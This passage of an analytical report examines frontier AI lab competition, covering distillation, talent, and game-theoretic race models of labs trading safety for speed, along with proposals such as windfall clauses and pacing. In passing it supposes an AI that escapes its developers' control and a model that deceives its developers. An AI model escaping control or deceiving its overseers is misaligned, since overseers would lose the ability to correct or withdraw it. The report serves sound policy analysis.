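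Distillation can work very well. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3 per cent on the mathematics test MATH, and a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 94.3 per cent after training on R1's outputs. The smallest Qwen model in the comparison scored 83.9 per cent on MATH, but only 28.9 per cent on a harder mathematics test on which R1 scored 79.8 per cent. Distillation therefore loses more of the original model's performance when the new model is much smaller or the problems are harder.

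Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. If "several" means four, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute performs as if it had 40 per cent. The lab still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

Distillation makes it harder for any lab to take the whole market, since the leader pays for a discovery and its rivals get part of the benefit. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have obtained as much as 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) that way. Customers gain from the cheaper models, but the leader doesn't, and it can respond by selling its best model only to selected customers or not selling it at all. A lab that keeps its best model private gives up revenue to protect its lead, which makes sense only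 if the lead is worth more than the revenue.

### Talent

Hiring looks like the most clearly zero-sum part of the contest, because a researcher can't work full-time for two labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. It also reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. According to The Information, she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

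A researcher's knowledge is different, because the old lab still has it after the researcher leaves. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on that design years before it hired him. Similarly, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model that won Jumper his Nobel, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, several other labs released their own within months.

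Moving to another lab can also make a researcher more productive. Top researchers told Axios that they care about access to computing power and the freedom to pursue their own approach, as well as money. If Google had no room on its main training run for someone's idea and Anthropic did, the move would produce research that neither lab would otherwise have had.

But frequent moves have downsides for everyone. They interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay, and labs pay repeatedly to recruit the same few people. Companies also dispute which knowledge an employee may take with them. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

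Researchers moving between labs doesn't make the labs more equal, either. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI. Researchers who want more compute also tend to move to labs that already have it. So although knowledge spreads to poorer labs, many of the people who produce it go to richer ones. Some researchers told Axios that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. A lab would also need AI to take over more of this work to gain a decisive lead.

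### The case for a decisive lead

The argument that frontier AI is a winner-take-all market starts with a feedback loop, in which a lab uses its best model to do AI research and the research produces a better model that does it faster. A small lead could then become a very large one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that closing this loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic also told investors its models "increasingly perform our research".

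In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. By November, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research, but Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to extra compute.

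Faster progress can make a lab's lead matter much more, even though it doesn't by itself lengthen the lead. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B, and both have the same chips, staff and methods. B reaches A's present level in three months, however fast they are both progressing. If their software doubles in efficiency every six months, A's is 1.4 times as efficient as B's. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to one month, A's is eight times as efficient, though the lead is still three months.

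To make that lead decisive, A would have to use the three months to do something that B couldn't copy or undo later. For example, A might earn enough to buy most of the next year's chips, or its government might stop other labs from catching up. A would have to act quickly and be sure that its lead was real.

Unequal compute can widen a lead more directly. In Greenblatt's formula, progress depends on both labour and compute, so a lab with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's compute progresses at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. But if AI does all the research, a lab's labour also depends on how many chips it has to run the AI on. The smaller lab then has a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the compute, and progresses at only 10 per cent of the leader's speed. A rival with half the leader's compute would fall from 73 to 50 per cent. Both rivals would fall further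 behind every month.

That calculation leaves out what helps followers. They can distil the leader's public models, hire its staff and avoid its mistakes. Improvements may also get harder for the leader to find, and large training runs take time because their steps must run in sequence. The leading labs also have enough money to keep buying compute if they fall behind. These are good reasons to doubt that one lab will pull away from its closest rivals, but weaker reasons to think that a lab with a tenth of the compute will keep up.

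Secrecy makes the question harder to answer. Raschka's three-month gap is between models that anyone can use, but the employees who spoke to Mills described much stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't released. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, so if labs keep their best models for their own research, the public gap could stay at three months while the real one grows.

### How expectations change the contest

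Competition between two labs for a particular customer, researcher or shipment of chips is close to zero-sum, but competition for total revenue clearly isn't. Several labs could hold lasting positions if the market grows enough to meet their investors' expectations. Only a decisive lead would have to belong to one lab, and nobody knows whether such a lead is possible.

The answer therefore depends on how likely someone thinks a decisive lead is. Suppose the ordinary AI business is worth 100, shared among the labs, and a decisive lead would be worth 1,000 to the winner. For someone who puts the chance of a decisive lead at 1 per cent, the expected value of that prize is 10, so the market looks mostly shared, with a small winner-take-all component. At 20 per cent, the expected value is 200, twice the value of the whole ordinary business. Two people at the same lab could agree on every revenue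 figure and still disagree about whether they are in a zero-sum contest.

A company that expects one developer to gain a decisive lead also has more reason to worry about its rivals' other gains, such as revenue. OpenAI's extra $6 billion a quarter did Anthropic little harm as long as both companies were growing. But if OpenAI spends the money on chips that let it automate its research first, Anthropic has reason to want OpenAI to earn less.

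## Why would labs cut safety if a disaster hurts them all?

A lab may cut back on safety even though a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone, because the cut improves its chance of building AGI first while the extra risk falls on everybody. Economists and philosophers have modeled this race to work out how much safety a lab would give up and what would make it give up less.

### The Armstrong model

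Many later models build on the one in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

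The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. A team with capability of 0.9 and safety of 0.5 scores 0.4 and loses to a weaker team with capability of 0.7 and safety of 0.2, which scores 0.5.

Only the winner's precautions affect whether there is a disaster. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so in this example the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. It would have been 50 per cent if the stronger team had won.

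A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds safely, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The team's enmity, *e*, is how much it loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense depends on how bad the disaster would be, so it can be low even towards an enemy one hates. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that some scientists building the atomic bomb feared it might set off a reaction that destroyed all life. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Although he hated the enemy, his enmity on this scale was close to 0. He later decided he could accept a risk of up to about three in a million.

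### How much safety can the leader afford?

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. The leader can then take up to Δ more safety than its rival and still finish first, if we assume that it wins ties. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by going just below *s* − Δ. The rival therefore compares two payoffs:

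- cutting safety and winning: *s* − Δ
- letting the leader win: (1 − *e*)*s*

The rival has no reason to cut its safety as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *es* is no greater than Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, and safety can't go above 1, so

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues reach. With a lead of 0.2, it gives the following.

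| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

In the middle row, when the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing. It could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but winning would also be worth about 0.3, so it has no reason to. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the rival would get 0.36 by losing and almost 0.4 by winning, so it would cut its safety to win.

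The leader in this model would like to be completely safe, but it can't be because of what its rival would do. A bigger lead or lower enmity makes it safer.

The formula also implies that if two teams are exactly level, Δ is 0 and the winner takes no precautions unless enmity is also 0. Even two nearly friendly labs would then be certain to cause a disaster. This is because the highest score always wins in the model, so the tiniest cut in safety can decide the race. In reality, a slightly faster lab has only slightly better odds of winning. It's still plausible that close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones, and the leading labs are close.

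### Why the worst case still isn't zero-sum

Even at *e* = 1, the contest isn't strictly zero-sum. If either lab wins safely, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. But in a disaster both get 0, so the expected total payoff depends on how careful the winner is. With a lead of 0.2, the expected total is 0.2, and with complete safety it would be 1.

The rival in this example gains nothing from a safer race, because it gets 0 either way. But before the two labs know which of them will be ahead, each expects 0.1 from the race (half of 0.2) and 0.5 from a contest in which both are completely safe. Both would therefore gain from agreeing at that point to be completely safe, even if each sees the other's success as no better than a disaster.

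Enmity could in principle be higher than 1, and a lab would then prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues left that case out.

### Is it safer not to know?

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that information about capability can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

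| What each team knows | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety may cause a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, since it would rarely win by being careful. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Total ignorance is always safest, but the second column shows that making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

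This is a weak argument for secrecy between real labs, because information in the model means only who is ahead. Teams already know exactly how dangerous their AI is, so they can't discover a new risk and become more careful. They also can't use what they learn to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. When OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses in November 2026, it revealed something about its capability, which could make the race worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI did so to help set limits on development, which the model doesn't include. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

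### Sharing the prize

If enmity makes labs cut safety, one remedy is to make losing less painful. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the Armstrong model. If the winner donates a share *τ* of the prize, then

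effective enmity = *e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

Here *d* measures how much a lab minds the money going to those causes instead of to itself. At 0 the lab doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it thinks the donation is worthless.

The worst row of the earlier table has enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the labs promise to donate 90 per cent of the prize, and value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep (*d* = 0.5), effective enmity falls to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. This is less than the lead, so the leader can be completely safe. Its payoff rises from 0.2, a 20 per cent chance of 1, to a certain 0.55. The loser's payoff rises from 0 to 0.45, since it also values the donations.

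Labs gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous. A leader ahead by 0.8 would already have safety of 0.8, so it would refuse to pledge 90 per cent, which would give it a payoff of only 0.55. It would accept a pledge of one third, which would be enough to make it completely safe and would give it a payoff of 0.83. The right pledge therefore depends on how close the race is, which the labs may not know when they sign.

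The clause could fail in several ways. Bova and colleagues suggest that it should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no one gives up money while a rival keeps its own, but this would let a single company block it. The winner might also refuse to pay, and a company that had just built AGI could be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. Bova and colleagues find that labs would rarely want to withdraw during the race when they learn who is ahead, but the temptation to break the promise is greatest afterwards, when the winner has the money.

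A windfall clause also does little to reduce enmity that isn't about money. The lab in the earlier example cared only about how much good AGI does, but its enmity was still 0.8 because it valued its own success at 10 and its rival's at 2. If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's staff fear what OpenAI would do with AGI, they would fear it almost as much if OpenAI gave most of its profits to charity, because OpenAI would still control the AGI.

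### Do more competitors make it worse?

In the Armstrong model, extra teams usually increase the danger. With μ = 0.5, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster is 83 per cent for two teams and 92 per cent for five. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

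*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources, such as staff and compute, between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk that AGI causes "doom" but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

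They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size. Above it, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. As Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm that leaves the race still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

As an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and whoever wins has a 60 per cent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and losing is worth −6. A firm with a one-in-four chance of winning expects −5 if it stays in the race and −6 if it leaves, because another firm still wins. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0, but no firm gains by leaving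 on its own.

That changes if leaving makes the others safer. If the firm's withdrawal cut the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent, it would expect better than −5 and should leave. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm that stays may benefit if it can credibly commit to being slower and safer, because its competitors should slow down too.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. In a market with few firms, it can still lower the risk of disaster because they spend some of the extra on safety, but past the critical market size it raises the risk. Limits on compute, which governments often propose as a safety measure, could therefore increase the risk in a small market.

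Polborn's earlier model has the opposite result for the number of competitors. A single developer is safest, but two rivals are the worst case and further rivals make everyone less reckless. In that model, each player's technology is in use at once, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on whichever player is least cautious. Loosening the restrictions on a technology makes it more likely to win. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the gain from loosening them slightly is roughly proportional to

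(*N* − 1)/*N*²

where *N* is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. In a crowded field, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins.

The models give different results because they differ in where the risk comes from. Mergers should help if the risk comes from whichever lab wins and more labs means less safety work at each, but merging two careful labs does little if the risk comes from the most reckless one. In Polborn's model, all players end up equally lax, and how lax depends only on the player who most wants to win. The careful players see no point in holding back when someone else has already created the risk. This weakens the case for joining the race to make it safer.

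### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

Labs would have some reason to hurry even without competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the pressure to hurry into three parts and quantifies each. In its model, three labs develop AI during a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. A lab that moves more slowly learns more about safety before reaching each new level of capability.

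Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger of catastrophe before a lab accepts it. He measures that danger by cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks. With his baseline numbers, a racing lab accepts the delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points.

| Reason to hurry | Points of hazard |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard | 0.50 |
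| Contest | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **about 8.3** |

Discounting is the ordinary preference for having money sooner, here 3 per cent a year or 0.25 per cent a month. Shared hazard arises because a catastrophe destroys what all three labs have at stake, while each counts only its own loss. A lab therefore wants 0.75 points of safety in return for a month's delay, three times the 0.25 points the labs would want if they decided together. The other 7.5 points come from the contest, since arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of beating its rivals to a commercial prize.

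Discounting and shared hazard alone would hardly produce a race. Gan also calculates the effect of removing the contest, the shared-hazard problem or both.

| Pressures that remain | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and shared hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting and contest | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting only | 0.06% | 6% |

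The last row shows what the labs would choose if they were all bound by one rule, which they set to maximise their combined payoff. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the possible improvement. If we remove the shared-hazard problem first, removing the contest then cuts the chance from 33 to 6 per cent, which is 39 per cent of the improvement. The contest's share depends on the order because the two pressures multiply each other. Its average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

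Shared hazard becomes the bigger problem if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the improvement if Gan does it first and 20 per cent if he does it second, an average of 44 per cent.

These numbers rest on assumptions, not measurements. Gan takes the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. He then sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that choice. The 7.5 points are therefore what discounting and shared hazard don't explain. If real labs hurry for some other reason, such as needing revenue to pay for their data centres, the 7.5 points include that effect too. The model also leaves out the money labs earn along the way,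 so it understates the cost of slowing almost to a halt.

The comparison between a large prize and a small one is more useful than any single figure. In the baseline, a winning lab gets four times as much as a losing one, an enmity of 0.75. If Gan shrinks the prize so that the winner gets only twice as much, enmity falls to 0.5. Labs then use 8 per cent of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. This supports the idea behind the windfall clause, and it makes evidence on whether frontier AI is a winner-take-all market relevant to safety.

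Gan's result on openness also qualifies the argument, from the Armstrong model, that labs are safer not knowing how far along their rivals are. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Knowing that a rival is ahead may tempt a lab to cut corners, but having the rival's findings removes the lead. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign competitors.

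### Does safety always slow a lab down?

In the Armstrong model, every bit of safety slows a lab by the same amount. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for this burden, meaning the extra time and computing power that safety takes. Long tests before a release do impose this tax, but some safety work takes little extra time or computing power, and some makes a product better. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality.

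A model with safety below 0.4 might be too unreliable to sell. In that case, the first 0.4 of safety wouldn't slow a lab down, and a rival couldn't catch up by going below it. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader could still win with safety of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 40 per cent without any change in enmity.

Labs might respond to more productive safety research by going faster. In Gan's model, a 25 per cent increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept the same pace. But they raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 per cent. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

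### Do customers pay for safety?

A lab has another reason to be careful if customers will pay for safety. Most models of AI races leave customers out or give the whole prize to whoever finishes first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a lab that sells access to its AI to business customers, who bear some of the cost when the AI goes wrong. Safer AI saves them money, so the lab can charge them more. Competition between the customers generally makes the lab invest more in safety.

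Some evidence suggests that individuals will pay too. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service wouldn't leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who chose to use the personalised AI were willing to pay more than that. But the guarantee was perfect, which would rarely be possible with a real label.

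*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people on what they would pay for AI to take over various tasks. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but trust made no significant difference to how much they would pay. A lab with a reputation for safety might therefore win more customers without being able to charge each of them more. A lab can also earn trust through advertising without becoming safer, or lose it over a harmless mistake.

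Customers mainly pay for safety that protects them. Suppose a bank would lose $1 million if its AI model leaked customer records, and a safer model lowers the chance of a leak by one percentage point. The bank should be willing to pay up to $10,000 extra. If the safer model also makes a worldwide catastrophe slightly less likely, everyone benefits, including companies that don't buy it, so the bank and its competitors have little reason to pay more for that benefit.

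*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition should make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research into rare catastrophes. As evidence, it cites a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers may even oppose a safety measure. For example, Zarkesh counted Anthropic's decision to keep offering zero data retention as a retreat on safety, but the option suits clients who don't want the company to store their data.

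Customer demand could therefore lead labs to provide something like the free 0.4 of safety in the earlier example. It would do much less to encourage the rest, which protects the public from disasters that no customer expects to pay for. The two kinds of safety overlap, because a method that stops a model from deceiving a bank may also help stop a more capable one from deceiving its developers. But a lab that provided only as much safety as its customers demanded would provide too little.

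### What if labs can wait and see?

In these models, each lab makes a single choice. Armstrong and colleagues see that choice as the end of a gradual process, in which each team trims its safety a little in response to the others until no one wants to change. Real labs decide again with every release. In models where labs respond to each other over time, results can be safer, because a lab can reward a rival's restraint, but they can also be less safe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, and pairs in which both players had chosen it tended to keep doing so.

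A lab also has a selfish reason to delay release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release an AI now or test it first and perhaps release it later. The first to release wins a larger market share, but its release also shows whether the technology is safe. Because the two companies use similar methods, the one that waited learns a lot about its own AI at no risk to itself.

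When the risk that the technology is unsafe is low, the advantage of going first can make both companies release too early. As the risk grows, each would rather let the other go first. When it is high enough, both test first and release only if the tests go well. This result is more hopeful than the Armstrong model, in which being second never has an advantage of its own. But it depends on Choi and colleagues' explicit assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe AI before it does any further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but an AI that had escaped its developers' control might be impossible to withdraw, and the lab that had waited would then suffer too.

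## When would rival labs slow down together?

Rival labs could voluntarily slow down together if each makes its caution depend on what the others do. This works only if the payoffs are right and the labs can see enough of one another's progress.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five conditions that make it easier for competing companies to develop AI responsibly. They use "cooperation" to mean only that each company maintains an acceptable level of safety work, so the companies can still compete on everything else.

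The conditions come from one inequality. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. The lab does better by being careful too if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is the lab's payoff if both labs are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it goes fast, and *d* if both go fast. In the stag hunt at the start of this report, these were 4, 0, 3 and 1, so *p* had to be above one half.

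Trust is one of the five conditions, and it means a higher *p*. For example, a lab will trust a rival more if an outside evaluator confirms that the rival finished its safety tests. The other four change the payoffs, which changes how much trust the lab needs.

| Condition | Example | Change in payoff | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Hospitals start buying AI once both labs test it thoroughly | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | 1/3 |
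| Low exposure | Long contracts keep a careful lab's customers while it tests | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Customers wait for the tested model instead of buying the rushed one | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | If both labs rush, customers stop trusting either of them | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

In this example, half a point of protection for a lab that is careful alone helps as much as a full point added to the reward for joint caution. Enmity offsets that protection, because a lab that dreads its rival's success loses more by being careful alone. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This promise could help, because a careful leader that believed it would have less reason to fear that OpenAI would overtake it by rushing.

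Trust alone can't get rival labs to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs have to change first. Askell and colleagues think such a change is why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, lawsuits and lost customers have made carelessness expensive for them.

Trust can also build on itself. If a lab shows it is being careful, its rival has more reason to be careful, which gives the first lab more reason to continue. Distrust can build the same way, and one misunderstood action could start it. A lab can guard against this by forgiving an occasional lapse. Real labs also have to decide what counts as a lapse, since safety work comes in degrees and a company may neglect it without meaning to.

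### A race against a safety threshold

These conditions leave open how dangerous AI must be before labs would hold back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works this out for two companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh asked when companies would keep to a safe pace without government intervention, and published their model that September, soon after Amodei called for pacing.

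At every moment, each company chooses a speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold represents how capable AI can become before it outruns safety research and society's preparations. This threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, which is less than 1.

There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one passes it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. During a pause, the danger continues until the threshold rises to the level of the AI that already exists.

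Before any disaster, a company earns profit at the rate

profit = exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate *β*. They assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both companies earn more when they advance equally. Progress is therefore positive-sum, leaving aside its danger.

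Suppose both companies start at the threshold. If they pace, they both move at speed *g* and stay on the threshold, where there is no risk, and their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*). If they race, their profits grow faster, at rate *α* − *β*, but they face a hazard *λ*, the yearly rate at which disasters occur. Here I assume the hazard is constant above the threshold, although the model also allows it to grow with distance from the threshold.

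An income that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate *x* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) today. The hazard works like extra discounting, because it reduces the chance that later profits ever arrive. So

value of pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

value of racing = 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which means that

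*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. The discount rate *r* cancels out.

For example, let *g* = 0.5, *α* − *β* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.4. Pacing is worth 1/(0.4 − 0.15), or 4 times a company's current yearly profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.1 + *λ*), which is also 4 when *λ* is 0.15. The companies prefer pacing together only if the hazard from racing, *λ*, exceeds 0.15, which is about a 14 per cent chance of disaster each year.

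### Why both might race when both prefer pacing

That condition compares what the companies get if they make the same choice. A company gives up more by slowing down alone. Suppose it has a small lead, is level with the safety threshold and expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to speed *g*, it avoids the hazard *λ* for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival's slower progress restores some of that growth.

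If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.2, a lab loses 0.15 by slowing down together with its rival and 0.25 by slowing down alone. These two numbers divide the possible hazards into three regions.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing |
| 0.20 | 18% | 3.3 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 26% | 2.5 | 4.0 | Pacing |

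Below 0.15, both companies earn more by racing, so they face no dilemma, although everyone else still bears the risk. Above 0.25, the danger is so great that a leader would slow down even against a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is then not an equilibrium, at least for companies that consider only the current state of the race.

When the hazard is between 0.15 and 0.25, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 0.20, for instance, a company that slows alone avoids the hazard but loses 0.25, so neither company wants to slow down while the other races. A company that isn't ahead gains even less from slowing alone, because the danger depends on the more capable company. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader that slows down until its racing rival catches up loses only about 1.5 per cent of its value, but that is enough to make it race.

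The model also helps with the question of whether labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Suppose the two companies had to commit forever to either pacing or racing, with a hazard of 0.20. The same profit formula gives these values:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4.0, 4.0 | 1.8, 5.0 |
| **A races** | 5.0, 1.8 | 3.3, 3.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, one that breaks away can't expect its rival to keep pacing. If the rival immediately starts racing too and never stops, breaking away is worth 3.3 instead of 5.0. Pacing is worth 4.0, so neither company breaks away as long as it expects this response. The game is then much more like a stag hunt, even though the profits and the danger haven't changed.

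A permanent race is a harsh punishment for one lapse. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a milder one, in which the company that has fallen behind races until it catches up. If the leader isn't too far above the safety threshold, it may wait for its rival, and then both return to pacing.

### Starting late, and disagreeing about the danger

Pacing is harder to arrange once the companies have passed the threshold, because they then have to stop completely and wait for safety to catch up. While they wait, their profits don't grow and the danger remains. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.20, waiting is worthwhile only if safety catches up in less than about seven months. If it would take longer, both companies keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. At a hazard of 0.30, they would wait for up to fifteen months.

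Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss from slowing together falls from 0.15 to 0.06, and the loss from slowing alone falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Labs that pace would also move faster, because the threshold they follow would rise faster. But when the hazard grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

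The companies in the model know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, but real labs disagree about both. Suppose lab A thinks the hazard is 0.20 and lab B thinks it is 0.10. B expects a payoff of 5 if both race and 4 if both pace, so even a completely reliable promise from A wouldn't persuade B to slow down without evidence that the hazard is higher.

The hazards in this example are also very high. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is equivalent to a little over 1 per cent a year, if the risk is spread evenly. A lab with these invented profit figures would race at that level of danger if it cared only about money. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society. Getting labs to slow down at risks well below 14 per cent a year may require that the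 people who run them care about more than profit, or that the law makes them act as if they did.

### What if a lab can race in secret?

The threat to respond works only if rivals notice when a lab breaks away. Labs train and use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not see their latest progress. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, during which a rival can't see a lab's new capability and the capability produces neither profit nor danger.

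If developing safely means moving at half of full speed, and a rival takes six months to detect cheating, a company can secretly build a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then start racing too, but if both companies move at full speed, the lead never shrinks. A longer detection lag allows a larger lead and makes cheating more tempting.

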